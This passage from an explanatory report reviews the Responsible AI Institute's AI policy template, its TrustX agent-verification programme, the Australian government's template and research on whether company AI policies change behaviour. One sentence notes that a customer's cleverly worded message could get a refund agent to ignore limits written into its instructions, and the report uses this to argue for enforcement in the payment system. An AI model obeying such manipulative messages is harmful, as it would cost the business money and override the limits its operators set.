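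The daily limit in the last row matters because the limit on each refund doesn't cap the total. Suppose the agent handles 1,500 conversations a day and normally issues 90 refunds averaging €40, or €3,600 in total. If a fault made it pay €100 in every conversation, the shop would lose €150,000 in a day, even though every refund would be within the €100 limit. The daily limit caps the loss at €10,000.

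The shop's payment system should also refuse amounts over €100 itself, whatever the agent requests. Saxena asks whether a system's constraints are "clearly documented", and a shop could meet that by writing the limit into the agent's instructions, but a customer might then get the agent to ignore it with a cleverly worded message.

Saxena also warns that companies tend to give agents more permissions and tools over time without reassessing the risk. If the shop raises the limit to €300 for the Christmas season, that counts as a change, and the shop should run the tests again.

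Saxena gives the example of an unnamed bank that applied these principles by letting its agents retrieve and combine information but not approve transactions. The bank assigned an owner to each kind of action and reviewed data access quarterly. Saxena reports shorter review times and better readiness for audits but gives no figures.

### TrustX

TrustX is the institute's programme for verifying individual AI systems, especially agents, whereas RAISE Pathways covers the governance of a whole company. It has three components:

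- **Agent Risk Classification (ARC)** puts the agent in a risk tier.
- **Agent Controls and Evidence (ACE)** sets the safeguards and records for that tier.
- **Agent Risk Measurement (ARM)** evaluates the agent's behaviour continuously.

ARC classifies an agent by how independently it works, what it has authority to do, how many systems it can reach and how persistent it is. This fills a gap in the intake framework. Under the EU AI Act, the refund agent would probably count as a chatbot, and the shop would mainly have to tell customers they are dealing with AI. ARC should rate it higher because it issues refunds without approval. If the agent only proposed refunds and an employee issued them, its tier would presumably fall.

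A company that passes the checks receives a badge. The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* says that "your regulator recognizes it", but does not name any regulator that recognizes the badge.

The institute launched TrustX Health first, in Britain in December 2025, to verify, test and monitor agents in health and care. Its partners were a laboratory at the University of Cambridge, the health charity The King's Fund and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced TrustX for Finance on June 15, 2026. The programme centres on a working group led by banks, which can test agents in a closed environment before using them with real money. The group is starting with payments and automated commerce. The programme also covers existing systems that agents can reach and agents that banks buy from suppliers. The institute plans to publish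 the group's risk classifications and controls in a free registry. In August its TrustX page still marked the finance version "coming soon", so the June launch seems to have started the group's work rather than introduced a finished service.

On November 10, 2026, the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced the TrustX Assurance Lab, which it describes as an independent, vendor-neutral environment for testing the controls on autonomous AI. The lab is too new to judge, but tests of this kind could prove, for example, that the shop's payment system refuses a refund of €101, which a completed checklist can't do.

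## How the documents were received and what is known of their effect

There is little public evidence of how companies received the AI Policy Template. There seem to be no download figures or independent reviews, and no named company has publicly said it used the template, so there is no basis for calling it influential.

### Press, listings and testimonials

The press coverage from June 2024 is the weakest evidence. Fair Play Talks, a workplace news site, printed the institute's launch announcement almost word for word. Foundry's article, which Nordot carried, is better because it includes the interview with Drukarch, but it doesn't quote anyone who had used the template. Both interviewees in InformationWeek's *Nonprofit Launches Tools to Boost Responsible AI*, an article about the benchmarks that preceded the template, worked for the institute.

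A listing by an outside organisation is stronger evidence of how the template was received. AI Forum New Zealand puts it first among five resources for organisations writing an AI policy, alongside the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's own policy. The recommendation is one sentence long, and the forum doesn't say whether anyone had tried the template.

The Responsible AI Institute also publishes testimonials from people at KPMG, AMD and Further. The person at KPMG praises the institute's framework and verification, the one at AMD praises its working groups, and the one at Further praises the effect of outside verification on the company's board. These people have dealt with the institute directly, but none of them mentions the template, and the institute chose which comments to publish. The institute also advertises its validation of a generative AI system for one of Britain's four largest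 banks, which it doesn't name. The testimonials and the bank's case are evidence about the institute's services, not about whether the template works.

### Who can get the documents

Anyone can get the template for free by providing contact details, but the forms in the intake framework have had stricter terms. The Responsible AI Institute's undated page *Essential AI Use Case Framework* offered them to donors as a thank-you gift and to corporate members as part of their membership.

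A charity with ten staff could easily provide an email address and might be able to afford a donation, but it would have to donate before it could see whether the forms suited it. Corporate membership is a bigger step. The Responsible AI Institute's *Build AI governance with independent support* directs companies to a 30-minute introductory call to find the right tier, which is a lot of effort for a company that only wants a few forms.

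The contact form is a bigger obstacle to outside scrutiny. A researcher can fill it in and read the template, but readers of the resulting work can't follow a link to check a quoted clause. A customer whose supplier claims to follow the template has the same difficulty. Gradient Institute's *AI Policy Template for Australian NFPs* (2025), for not-for-profit organisations, is also available through an online form.

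### The Australian government's template

Australia's government publishes its template openly. The first version, the National AI Centre's *AI policy guide and template* (2025), came out in October 2025. The Australian Government's *AI policy guide and template* (2026) replaced it in May 2026.

| | RAI Institute | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | First page public, the rest by email after a form | Full text public |
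| Ready-made wording | "Actionable policy statements", in Drukarch's words | Seven policy statements, six roles, and short procedures for new uses, incidents and reviews |
| Length | Probably 3,000 to 4,000 words | 12 pages in 2025, roughly 1,500 words in 2026 |
| Upkeep | Launched in June 2024, no sign of the planned update | Revised after seven months |

Some of the Australian wording is ready to use. It defines an AI system and excludes spreadsheet formulas and simple "if–then" macros, which avoids some arguments about scope. It also requires a company to have an accountable person for each system before adopting it. Other clauses are vague. One requires "rigorous testing" but leaves the company to work out what that means. Unlike the institute's template, the Australian text has no separate part on procurement, so the template may well be more useful to a company that buys most of its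 AI.

The Australian Government's *Create an AI policy* lists points to check before publishing a policy, including what data staff can put into AI tools. The template has no rule on this, so a company has to write one, as well as fill in the blanks, to satisfy the government's own advice.

The 2026 revision is worse than the earlier version in some respects. It drops the editing suggestions and an appendix that pointed to a screening tool and a register template, both of which a small organisation could use instead of the institute's intake forms. The revised clause on human oversight sensibly takes account of how autonomous a system is, now that companies use agents, but its wording is garbled. It makes oversight "proportionate to how autonomous the AI identified impacts of the AI system are", apparently because an editor merged two drafts. A company that copied this into its policy would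 have a rule that nobody could follow. Both versions are public, so anyone can find the mistake.

### Can the institute be independent of its members?

Companies fund the RAI Institute through membership and can also receive its badges. The institute advertises co-authored research as a member benefit, and it wrote its inventory guide with Chevron. It is reasonable to ask whether the institute would publish a strict rule that its members disliked.

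The Responsible AI Institute answers that it has "no vendor agenda and no commercial stake in your AI systems". It doesn't sell the systems it assesses, but it has listed Amazon Web Services, a large seller of AI services, among its members. In February 2025 it said it had developed its own planned AI agents with "leading cloud and AI tool vendors". It also licenses parts of TrustX to partners that advise clients on agents. These relationships give it a financial interest in keeping the companies happy, even if it has none in any particular AI system.

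Manoj Saxena, the institute's founder, told InformationWeek in 2023 that the goal was to be "like a bond rating agency for AI". The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because bond issuers pay the large rating agencies, and critics blamed this arrangement for overly generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

There is no evidence that a member has weakened any of the institute's documents. The conflict of interest also matters less for the template than for the badges, because a company can read a weak clause and strengthen it, while a customer who sees a badge has to trust the assessment behind it.

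### Rules for fixed systems, applied to agents

Another objection is that policies written for fixed systems fit AI agents poorly. The institute agrees, warning in *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?*, an undated post probably from around 2026, that governance based on "fixed workflows, static approvals, or manual reviews" probably won't hold up.

In the post, the institute also criticises the two standards behind the template. It says ISO/IEC 42001 gives no practical guidance on setting limits for autonomous behaviour, and the NIST AI RMF doesn't define how much autonomy is acceptable. The template drew on both in 2024, so it probably has the same gaps. *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook*, from another US nonprofit, BBB National Programs, likewise argues that most such frameworks, including NIST's, assumed that systems would stay under human control.

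The institute recommends TrustX and its other programmes as the solution, so it benefits from pointing out the problem. The criticism is still sound, but it applies to some clauses more than others. A company can keep a rule that a named person answers for each system, since that works just as well for an agent. It can rewrite a rule that requires only a single approval before launch, which works less well for an agent, especially one that later starts passing tasks to other agents.

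### Do company AI policies change behaviour?

The most basic objection is that a company can adopt a generic policy without changing its practices. The Responsible AI Institute presents the template as a starting point and tells companies to adapt it to their needs and systems. That is good advice, but employees may not read even a well-adapted policy.

No study has tested whether this template changes what companies do. Researchers have studied other AI policies, forms and review boards, though rarely in ways that could show cause and effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt guidelines, policies and toolkits, but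 these often don't fit the particular products and daily work of the people meant to use them.

The most direct evidence on policies for staff comes from *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Of these, 103 said their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 121 said it had none or that they didn't know of one. Everyone answered eleven true-or-false questions about how ChatGPT handles data.

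On average, participants answered only 36% of the questions correctly, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Those whose employers had a policy did slightly better, but still averaged below 40%. The correlation between having a policy and the score was 0.15, so having a policy accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores (0.15² ≈ 0.02). The policies may not have caused even this small difference, because companies that care about privacy may both write policies and hire people who know more about it. Only 12 of the 103 participants said their employer required training before use, which may help explain why the difference was so small.

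People at companies with a policy also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. People who worried more about privacy used it less, but only at companies without a policy. Nirschl and colleagues think that employees without rules fall back on their own judgement. If so, a policy may encourage AI use as much as it restrains it. The survey did not measure whether anyone obeyed the rules, and the data date from around early 2024, before many companies had business versions of ChatGPT.

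According to KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), 44% of employees admit to using AI in ways that violate company policy. KPMG, a member of the RAI Institute, also surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries with Melbourne Business School between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the company blog ivee, almost half admitted to breaking company policy on AI, for example by putting confidential information into free public tools. These figures show that a policy alone doesn't secure compliance, but the same employees might have taken more risks without one.

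Some people break rules because they misunderstand them. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, then asked 145 clients who hire freelancers about their expectations and AI policies. They then showed the clients' policies to 100 new freelancers and asked what each policy allowed.

The freelancers intended to follow the policies but often misread them. They tended to think that policies banning AI or limiting it to minor tasks allowed more than the client meant, and that policies encouraging heavy use or full automation allowed less. Much of the confusion was about what counts as "minor". Freelancers saw data analysis as minor if it involved no sensitive data, while clients saw it as major if they had hired someone specifically to analyse data. Phrases such as "using AI with common sense" did not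 help. Freelancers who had previously worked under an explicit AI policy read the new ones more accurately.

The study looked at freelancers rather than employees, and it measured only what they intended to do. Still, it suggests that companies could improve any template by adding, after each general rule, an example of something the rule allows and an example of something it forbids.

Clear instructions don't help if people see no reason to follow them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023, and interviewed five of its staff. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training, but the data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer would use them only if they were mandatory. Another team filled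 them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The study covers only one organisation, but that organisation had many of the documents the RAI Institute recommends.

Nahar and colleagues then studied 29 practitioners. Some read ordinary stories about harm from AI, while others read surprising and severe ones relevant to their own systems. The second group spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms and found five times as many new categories of them. This suggests that a company should explain what could go wrong with a team's own product before giving the team a form. The result is short-term, though, and doesn't show that anyone built a safer system.

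There is also a gap between what companies announce and what they do, though its size is uncertain. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, analysed public information from nearly 3,000 companies. According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, 44% of the companies have an AI strategy and 10% have publicly committed to a governance framework. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. That figure is probably too high, because some companies surely conduct assessments without publishing them.

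There is less research on review boards, and it is older. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort conducted interviews between July and September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Thirteen of the interviewees' organisations had a policy or procedure for responsible AI. Eight had a review board, and all eight also had a policy. Four interviewees doubted that policies would achieve much without other supporting measures.

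Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead, while the other three could only advise. Most interviewees regarded boards as promising, but nobody could say when a board counted as successful. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, which measures how busy they are. One financial organisation used the absence of public failures, but an organisation whose board never met could also go some time without one.
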